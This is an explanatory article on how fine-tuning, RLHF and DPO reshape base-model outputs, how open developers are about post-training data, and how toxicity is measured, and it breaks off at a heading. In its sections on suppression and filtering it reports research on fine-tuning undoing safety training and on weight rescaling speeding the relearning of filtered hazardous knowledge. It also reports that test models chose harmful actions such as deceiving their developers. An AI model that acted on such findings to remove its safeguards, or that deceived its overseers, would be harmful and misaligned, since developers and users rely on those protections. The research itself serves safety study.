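# What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback remove from a base model's outputs, and whether the training data should be open to inspection

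## Base models, post-training and the data it uses

Developers first train a large language model only to predict text, which produces a base model. A base model will continue almost any passage, including abuse, falsehoods and the menus and footers of obscure websites. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, a much smaller phase that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Post-training changes how the model responds to people, making some outputs common and others rare. Commercial developers mostly keep the data for this phase private, so outsiders can't inspect what shaped the finished model.

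### How a base model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker or the text reaches the length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an answer with a probability of 0.18. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt form the model's output distribution, which post-training changes.

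Nathan Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) compares how two models continue the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name, then adds the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a search query about plant breeders' rights and a calendar note on the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training that same base model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Post-training removed the stray web text and made the model stop after answering.

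Base models often continue a question instead of answering it. An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the base version of GPT-3 continuing "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as if the line came from an exam paper. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an example from Ministral-3-8B-Base, a small model from the French company Mistral. Asked to list three causes of the First World War, the model produced the layout of a homework-help site, with user numbers and timestamps but no causes. The document suggests that the passage may be a verbatim fragment of the training text. The software was set to pick the most likely token nearly every time, so the output was not a fluke.

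Developers change base models to make them more convenient to use and, more importantly, to reduce harmful and false outputs. CSET notes that base models imitate the racist and sexist text in their training data, repeat common misconceptions and invent citations. It also notes that pre-release versions of GPT-4 gave advice on laundering money and buying unlicensed guns.

### The stages of post-training and their records

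Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer assembles prompts, each paired with the answer it wants, and continues next-token training on them. *Instruction Tuning and Chat Models*, a set of course notes from the Technical University of Berlin, gives an example record. A system message assigns the model the role of a wireless engineer, a user message asks for an explanation of a radio technique, and the ideal answer follows, with marker tokens between the parts. Training adjusts the model only on the tokens of the answer. Nothing in the record identifies a bad answer, so SFT can make an unwanted output rarer only by making other outputs more likely.

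Preference training supplies the missing negative signal. Each record is a preference pair, made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a description of the ocean in all lowercase. The chosen answer complies, and the rejected answer says the same thing with ordinary capitals. Labellers often use a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the result to a plain choice before training, which discards how strong the preference was. Both answers in a pair can be wrong, as Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data, and the model can still learn from the comparison.

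In classic RLHF, the pairs first train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual statistical form, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that labellers will prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. If A scores two points higher, the prediction rises to about 88 per cent. Training sets the scores so that these predictions fit the recorded choices. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

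A language model can also supply the label. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, the model compares the two answers according to written instructions, so those instructions become part of the training data. CSET describes a version that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2022 as Constitutional AI. A model answers prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites its own answers. The rewritten answers become SFT records. An AI grader then supplies the preferences for a further round of reinforcement learning.

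Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers. Each training record pairs a prompt with something to check the answer against. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the checkers used for Ai2's model family of that name. For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. For instructions such as a word limit, functions check that the answer meets every constraint. Open-ended chat has no such test, so a second language model scores the answer between 0 and 1.

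These records contain no example answer for the model to imitate. The model writes its own attempts during training, and in the larger Olmo 3 runs they averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Someone who reads the dataset sees the questions and the marking scheme, but not the attempts that earned rewards, unless the developer saved those too.

### Who produces the data, and how much of it there is

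The lecture notes *COSI 230B 2025 Lecture 18 Preference Annotation RLHF* (2025) report that about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF. They wrote some 13,000 demonstrations and ranked answers to 33,000 prompts, with four to nine answers per prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so the comparisons far outnumbered the prompts.

Developers now buy human labelling from specialist vendors. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The default terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data, so a developer that wanted to open its records might need the vendor's consent. The instructions on what labellers should prefer usually stay private as well. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy. Ordinary users also label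 data when they choose between two chatbot replies or click a thumbs-up.

In the open datasets, by contrast, other models wrote most of the answers. Olmo 3 has the fullest public account. Its "Think" line, which reasons at length before answering, used about 2.27 million SFT examples. Many of the chat prompts came from real users' conversations with chatbots, but two earlier models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues then removed, among other things, answers that mentioned other AI developers and reasoning that reflected "Chinese political values". Ai2 links to its filtering scripts, so readers can see the rules for removing examples as well as the examples that were kept.

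Ettinger and colleagues built the 200,000 preference pairs for the same line without comparing the two answers in each. They took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, assuming the larger model would reason better. Further SFT on the chosen answers alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference training on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The useful information was in the difference between the answers, so a reader who looked only at the chosen ones would miss it.

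The last part of the Think data is about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. All of this data is far smaller than the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining run. Even if every SFT example ran to 32,000 tokens, the cap that Ai2 set when it regenerated unfinished reasoning, the SFT data would total about 73 billion tokens, a little over 1 per cent of the pretraining text. Post-training took a larger share of the computing time, at nine of the roughly 56 days that Ai2 spent on its 32-billion-parameter Think model.

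A dataset's category labels are also a poor guide to its effects. Safety prompts make up about 4 per cent of the Think line's SFT examples and 6 per cent of its preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning prompts have no safety category. Yet the larger model's safety score hardly changed between SFT and DPO, from 64.8 to 65.3, then rose to 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 83.6 after 2,300. One guess is that the general-chat prompts caused the rise, since an AI judge scored those answers and may have favoured cautious ones.

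Ai2 trained two other lines from the same base model. The "Instruct" line, which answers directly, starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at that stage of training). It adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, and about 260,000 preference pairs. The "RL-Zero" line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared the lines in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to trace where answers lose variety.

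Even the base model was trained on some assistant data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into a middle phase of next-token training to prepare the model for later training. It is still a base model in the usual sense, but a comparison that starts from it will miss any changes those texts had already made.

### Which developers release what

Comparing a model before and after post-training requires the base checkpoint, and checkpoints from intermediate stages show when a change occurred. Explaining the change may also require the training data. As of late 2026, developers differ widely in which of these they provide.

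| Model and developer | Base checkpoint | Checkpoints between stages | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Apertus 1.5 (Swiss AI Initiative) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instella-MoE (AMD) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Yes, for most sizes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | No | No | No |

The fully open group has grown this year. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists its preference data among the downloads, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers every major stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Researchers already rely on such releases. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions, but could trace the change stage by stage only in the OLMo and Apertus families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used checkpoints from OLMo 2 and 3, Tülu 3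 and the older Zephyr, all of which were free to download this autumn without special permission.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, but their developers don't release the training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) measured how much developers disclose about pretraining, using 24 yes-or-no criteria. The 27 open-weight releases in their sample met 5.2 criteria on average, compared with 16.1 for 14 more open releases. Scores did not reliably improve within model families. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases, the score fell 11 times and rose six times. The audit deliberately excludes post-training, so it doesn't measure whether developers disclose more about that stage.

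The makers of leading commercial models disclose the least. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic sources. It says that post-training aimed to align the model with the values in a published constitution, and that workers hired through data platforms help by choosing between answers. It gives no counts or sample records. The University of New Mexico authors say that all the major laboratories publish research on their methods but not the specific choices behind a given product. Some older material is public. Anthropic once released a set of human comparisons, which India's government data portal, AIKosh, lists as *Anthropic HH-RLHF*, with labels showing which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless.

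Data from human judgments is the least open part of post-training. Lambert, one of the Olmo 3 developers, writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The HelpSteer datasets from the chip company NVIDIA come closest. Evidence from open models therefore mostly concerns answers that machines wrote and ranked, and it may not apply to a commercial model that thousands of paid workers and users have helped to shape. Lambert writes that the link from training data to behaviour "stays largely unaudited".

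## What it means for an output to be removed

Anyone who wants to trace a missing output to the training data must first know in what sense it is missing. Suppose a base model, asked to comment on a bad poem, insults the poet one time in ten, and the finished chatbot seems never to. There are four possible explanations.

The insult may only have become rarer, now appearing once in several thousand answers. The chatbot may instead refuse to be rude about the poem. The model may have kept the full ability to write insults but almost never use it, which is called suppression. Or the ability may be gone, either because later training destroyed it or because the model never learned it, which is called erasure.

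Users can see rarity and refusal, but they can't tell suppression from erasure by a model's ordinary answers, because those terms describe what the model could still do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 1.8 billion parameters, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text without its medical content, and then taught all of them to refuse health questions in a single sentence. The most thoroughly filtered model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one. A user would have seen the same kind of refusal from both, but only the unfiltered model had much medical knowledge.

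One way to detect suppression is to train the model a little more and see whether the output comes back. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with models of 1.7 billion parameters. After safety fine-tuning, the models complied with almost no harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the model with standard pretraining complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests. Maths problems can't have taught it the harmful answers, so it must have kept the ability to give them.

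### How RLHF changes the probabilities

In RLHF, developers usually want higher rewards without a wholesale change in how the model writes. The training objective is therefore the average reward of the model's answers minus a penalty for moving away from the earlier output distribution. The penalty is a number, β (beta), multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero if the distribution hasn't changed.

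The distribution that does best on this objective has a simple form:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

- **Base probability** is the chance that the model gave this answer before the training. In practice the starting point is usually an SFT checkpoint, not the raw base model.
- **Reward** is the score that the reward model gives the answer.
- **β** sets the price of change. A high β keeps the model close to where it started.
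- **exp(x)** is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It is above 1 when x is positive, exactly 1 when x is zero, and between 0 and 1 when x is negative.
- **Z** is the sum of base probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

*EXACT* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023. Giving an answer more probability gains more of its reward but also raises the penalty. At the best distribution, moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing. That requires reward − β × log(new probability / base probability) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the starting belief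 and the reward as new evidence.

Suppose the base model gives a polite, a blunt and an insulting comment on the poem with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the reward model scores them 1, 0 and −2. If β is 0.5, the polite comment gets a weight of 0.60 × e², or 4.433, the blunt one stays at 0.30, and the insulting one gets 0.10 × e⁻⁴, or 0.0018. Dividing each weight by their total, 4.735, gives the new probabilities.

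| Answer | Base probability | Reward | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.60 | 1 | 0.936 | 0.839 |
| Blunt | 0.30 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Insulting | 0.10 | −2 | 0.0004 | 0.007 |

With β at 0.5, the insult's probability falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 2,600, so a service that received a million such requests would still produce nearly 400 insults. The probability never reaches zero, because exp(x) is positive for every x. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the general result that if the original model gives every answer a probability above zero, so does the best distribution under the penalty.

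The blunt answer, though harmless, also loses almost four-fifths of its share because the reward model scored it lower than the polite one. The low score for insults did not cause this loss. If the blunt answer had also earned a reward of 1, its probability would have risen slightly, to 0.333, and the insult's would still have fallen to about 0.0003. An auditor would find the cause in the comparisons between polite and blunt answers, not in the data on insults.

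Doubling β to 1 makes both of the less favoured answers more likely. The blunt one keeps about half its original share, but the insult now appears about once in 144 answers. Because β applies to every answer alike, a developer who wants to suppress the insult but spare the blunt remark needs different rewards or a different kind of rule. Korbak and colleagues describe a target that gives forbidden outputs a probability of zero and leaves the rest in their original proportions. Here the probabilities would be 0.667, 0.333 and 0. If software can recognise every insult, it can get the same effect by discarding each one and drawing another answer.

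The formula raises the probability of a rare answer only slightly, even when the answer is good. Suppose the base model also gave an odd but useful comment with a probability of 0.001, and it earned the same reward as the polite one. At a β of 0.5, its probability would rise only to about 0.0016. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the method, because the update multiplies the old probability and so leaves a small one small.

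*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the same formula covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because only the source of the reward differs. If a checker gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, the probability of each correct answer grows by the same factor, so in theory the model would keep its original mix of correct solutions.

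### Where the formula is only an idealisation

Real training only approximates this result. The algorithm learns from answers that the model generates. An insult with a probability of 0.0004 will seldom be among them, so training has few chances to lower that probability further. The network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case a small β drives the model towards a few valid answers, even where the formula would have preserved many. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that the penalty often changes little compared with stopping the training early.

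Repeated training also weakens the penalty if a developer runs RLHF several times and measures each round's penalty from the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds have the same result as one round with β divided by k. Two rounds at a β of 1 would therefore give the probabilities in the table's β = 0.5 column. Someone who knew the published β but not the number of rounds would underestimate how far the model had moved.

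Some training has no penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β shrinks towards zero, the probability concentrates on the answers with the highest reward. In this example, the polite answer would have a probability of 1, and the blunt answer would disappear along with the insult. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because under plain reward maximisation any probability on the second-best answer lowers the expected reward. Training normally ends before the model reaches that point.

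SFT doesn't follow the formula either. It trains the model to match the distribution of answers in the training examples, whatever probabilities the base model gave them. If every example showed a polite comment, a model that fit them perfectly would again write a polite comment every time. DPO is closer to RLHF because its training rule comes from the same formula.

The rewards are also estimates of preferences that people don't fully share. Korbak and colleagues note that labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another on about 72 per cent of comparisons. A blunt answer could therefore get a low reward even if a sizeable minority preferred it.

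### Filtering the pretraining data instead

A developer can take some text out of the pretraining data so that the unwanted ability never develops, rather than relying on post-training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full dataset. For the most strictly filtered model, software dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist that the team drew up from papers on sensitive biology. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training run.

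O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they built stricter versions. On the version that hid the list of options from the model, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects showed no clear decline.

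They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with a post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the removed subject.

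The filtered models could still use the missing facts when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing them, so a chatbot with a search tool could produce the output that the filter was meant to prevent. Circuit breaking stopped this, and combining it with filtering worked best, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant passage.

Two studies from 2026 use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. The filtered models scored close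 to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens and the model with added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01 per cent of the text the model had trained on, so a determined attacker could still train it on that much.

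These studies treat slow relearning as a sign that the knowledge is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) challenge that inference in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, using the Deep Ignorance models themselves. They multiplied one set of weights by a constant and divided a matching set by the same constant. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives exactly the same answers, but further training changes it at a different speed.

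After 293 training updates on WMDP-Bio, the filtered model reached 58.5 per cent accuracy on its training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9 per cent. The filtered model reached 69.3 per cent with its weights rescaled. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may offer little or no protection against tampering once the effect of rescaling is taken into account.

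That conclusion goes a little beyond their numbers. On questions held back from training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54 per cent and the unfiltered one 60. The experiment covered one simple training method and a short attack, with three runs of each. The results don't show that the filtered models had the knowledge all along, since those models scored at chance on the strictest test before any tampering. But they do show that relearning speed alone is a poor measure of erasure, because it also depends on how the weights are arranged.

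### Why toxicity is different from knowledge

Filtering works less well against toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic documents made a model less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it. Maini and colleagues found that when they pretrained a model only on the web pages with the lowest harm rating, its compliance with harmful requests after the maths fine-tuning rose from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. They suggest that the model had seen too little harmful material to learn how to respond to it.

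Adding material worked better. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages as careful explanations, which lowered compliance to 33.6 per cent. Examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1 per cent, and texts explaining why certain acts are wrong to 20.0 per cent. Finally, they put warning tags in unsafe passages during pretraining so that software could later steer the model away from similar text, and compliance fell to about 8 per cent. When they used the tags only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30 per cent.

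In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. An automated scorer rated the models' outputs for toxicity from 0 to 100. Before post-training, a model trained with 10 per cent 4chan text scored 49.5 on one standard set of prompts, compared with 41.4 for a model trained only on clean text. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text scored lower than the clean one, at 27.5 compared with 38.9.

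Li and colleagues suggest that a model with more experience of toxic text forms a more distinct internal representation of it, which later training can target more precisely. The benefit was small with SFT, where the 4chan model scored 37.6 and the clean one 39.3, and the gains from DPO shrank once 4chan made up 20 per cent of the data. The experiment used only very small models. The model keeps its toxic ability throughout, so the later training suppresses that ability rather than removing it, and earlier exposure to toxic text makes the suppression easier.

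O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these findings with their own. Facts about a pathogen are precise and come from few documents, so a filter can keep them out. Rudeness and willingness to help with a harmful request need no special facts, and a model can pick them up from almost anywhere. This is still a hypothesis, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found a related problem in image generators. Models trained without any unsafe pictures still produced some, apparently by combining elements of safe ones.

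*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested 6.9-billion-parameter models that were told they were AI assistants and given a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers. A model with ordinary pretraining chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, and adding invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced it to 9 per cent. Another model was trained on extra stories about AI systems behaving badly. It did worse than the ordinary model at first, but better after both had the same post-training, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

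Some developers use both approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the pretraining text and then training the model separately for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering out harmful content, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how much. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same filtering tools can delete a historical event or a point of view. An auditor could read every post-training record for a model filtered this way and find no sign of the deletion.

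## Toxic content: what counts, and what happens to it inside the model

Someone has to decide which text is toxic, whether a developer filters it out of the pretraining data or suppresses it later. The datasets are too large for people to read, so researchers mostly use a classifier, a program that scores each passage. Since 2017 the usual choice has been the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service's last day is 31 December 2026.

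### How researchers measure toxicity

Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Its Perspective classifier gives a short text a score between 0 and 1, and researchers usually count anything above a threshold, such as 0.5 or 0.7, as toxic. The score reflects the classifier's confidence, so a text that scores 0.8 isn't necessarily twice as offensive as one that scores 0.4. The training labels don't quite match Jigsaw's definition. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the labelling scheme allowed a labeller to mark a rude comment as toxic even if it was unlikely to drive anyone away.

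Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing language models, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49 per cent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Toxicity figures from different years are therefore hard to compare, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after this month. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference.

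Results also depend on how researchers summarise the scores. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.2 per cent of outputs from GPT-2, an early base model from OpenAI, scored above 0.5, even with harmless prompts. Other papers report the share of prompts that yield at least one toxic output in several tries, which *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) calls the toxicity rate. If every prompt had a 4.2 per cent chance of yielding a toxic output on each try, the same model would have a toxicity rate of about 35 per cent over ten tries.

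People can rate toxicity too. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) asked labellers to judge the toxicity of outputs both on their own and relative to the prompt, since a mild continuation of a vicious sentence may be an improvement. The team had earlier asked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text.

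### Toxic text and unsuitable text

Ouyang and colleagues instead had labellers answer yes-or-no questions about whether an output denigrated a protected group, contained sexual or violent content, gave harmful advice, expressed an opinion or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. A polite erotic story, an endorsement of a political candidate and confident but wrong legal advice could all be unsuitable for a product without being rude. A developer may have sound commercial or legal reasons to suppress such outputs, but suppressing them doesn't make the model less toxic in Jigsaw's sense.

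A model's willingness to help with harmful requests is also distinct from the toxicity of its answers, because instructions for a crime can be polite. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measured both in a Llama model. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled rose during the experiment, while the average toxicity of its answers changed much less.

Researchers don't always separate these categories. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) includes flirtation and sexually explicit text among its dimensions of toxicity. It reports that post-trained models scored lower than base models on every dimension but remained relatively flirtatious. To interpret a claim that a model has become "less toxic", readers need to know which categories the test counted.

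Jigsaw defines toxicity by a remark's effect on people in a conversation, but Perspective classifies a short piece of text without information about who is speaking, whom they are addressing or what came before. It therefore has little to distinguish a slur shouted at a stranger from the same slur quoted in the victim's complaint. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it marked replies to hate speech as hateful and flagged slurs that had been reclaimed by the group they target. One of the toxic prompts that Zhang and colleagues analysed only explains that something is a play on a crude phrase.

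A historian who reprints a segregationist's speech isn't insulting the reader, and neither is a novelist who gives a villain abusive lines, but if a classifier sees only the abusive words, it must give them the same score wherever they appear. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, comes with a warning that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Frank medical writing is not toxic under the definition, but a classifier that reacts to words for sex and body parts may still flag it.

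Some newer classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, take a written policy along with the text. A developer can write the policy to allow quotation or fiction, so what counts as toxic depends on the policy's author. An outsider would need to read the policy to know what the filter removed.

### Whose language the filters misjudge

In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic because it named an identity. Later studies found that it flagged African American English more often than it should. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. It was too lenient towards some abuse in Hindi, giving one abusive word a score of 0.10 when the same insult in English scored 0.97.

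These errors carry over into language models when developers use such classifiers to choose training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English. The dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major pretraining datasets. Filters are probably not the only reason the shares are so small, since people use the dialect more in speech than in published writing. Post-training can add to the problem because reward models also tend to score text in the dialect lower, so a model may avoid it even if no one labelled it as toxic.

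Testing may not reveal the loss. If developers use Perspective both to filter the training text and to grade the model, the model scores well for avoiding the kind of text that the filter wrongly removed.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure these disparities but can't explain them. Jigsaw never documented who labelled the data, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the bias came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more than its competitors, and that closed classifiers could be worse.

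### How much toxic output post-training removes

The best-known early result comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT the same sentence openings and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt also told the models to be respectful, but it had no advantage without that instruction. Human ratings showed the same pattern. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

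The labelling rules may explain this. During training, labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user, even when a request was potentially harmful. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The preference data therefore taught the model to follow instructions, and it did so whether it was told to be respectful or abusive. The model trained only with SFT was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect it was writing very short or broken text.

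More recent models show a larger effect without a special instruction. Zhang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of two small open-weight models. With harmless prompts, the toxicity figure fell from 20.3 per cent in the base model to 2.6 per cent after post-training for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.7 to 4.7 per cent for Mistral 7B. With toxic prompts, the figures remained much higher after post-training, falling from 98.8 to 62.8 per cent for Llama and from 99.5 to 79.3 per cent for Mistral.

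Zhang and colleagues describe these percentages as average toxicity scores, but an average of 98.8 per cent would exceed the maximum score of 0.84 that they report for the same model and prompts. The percentages look more like the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output. The direction of the change is clear, but its exact size is uncertain.

### How DPO steered GPT-2 away from toxic words

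Output tests can't show whether toxic content has been suppressed or erased, so *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines the inside of a model, GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers, and their final values determine the probabilities for the next token.

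Each layer has 4,096 neurons, which do much of the adding to the residual stream. A neuron responds to a particular pattern in the stream with a number called its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, by the activation and adds the result to the stream. If a value vector points in the same direction as the model's representation of a swear word, a high activation makes that word more likely.

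Lee and colleagues first trained a classifier, or probe, to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream in the last layer. It was right 94 per cent of the time, and its weights gave a direction corresponding to toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Several made swear words more likely, and another did the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". To check that such vectors affect the output, they subtracted one of them from the stream as the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

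Next they built 24,576 preference pairs for DPO without asking people to choose between answers. Each prompt was a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred continuation was the one GPT-2 would normally write, and the rejected one was what GPT-2 wrote when software pushed it towards toxic text. Training brought no further improvement after about 6,000 pairs, by which point the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

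One of the test prompts was "You are such a piece of". The original model's most likely next word was a swear word. After DPO it was "work", but the swear word was still among the top five.

Training barely changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and found it was above 0.99 for every part of the model. The toxic value vectors were still there, but their activations had dropped because the residual stream had shifted away from the patterns that triggered them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset.

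The offset came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of these neurons were almost idle on the test prompts, and an idle neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. Training moved many of their value vectors slightly toward toxicity, but multiplying by a negative activation reverses a vector's direction, so together these changes pushed the stream away from toxicity. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were so small and widespread because the penalty in DPO discourages large departures from the original model.

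### Why toxic neurons explain only part of the change

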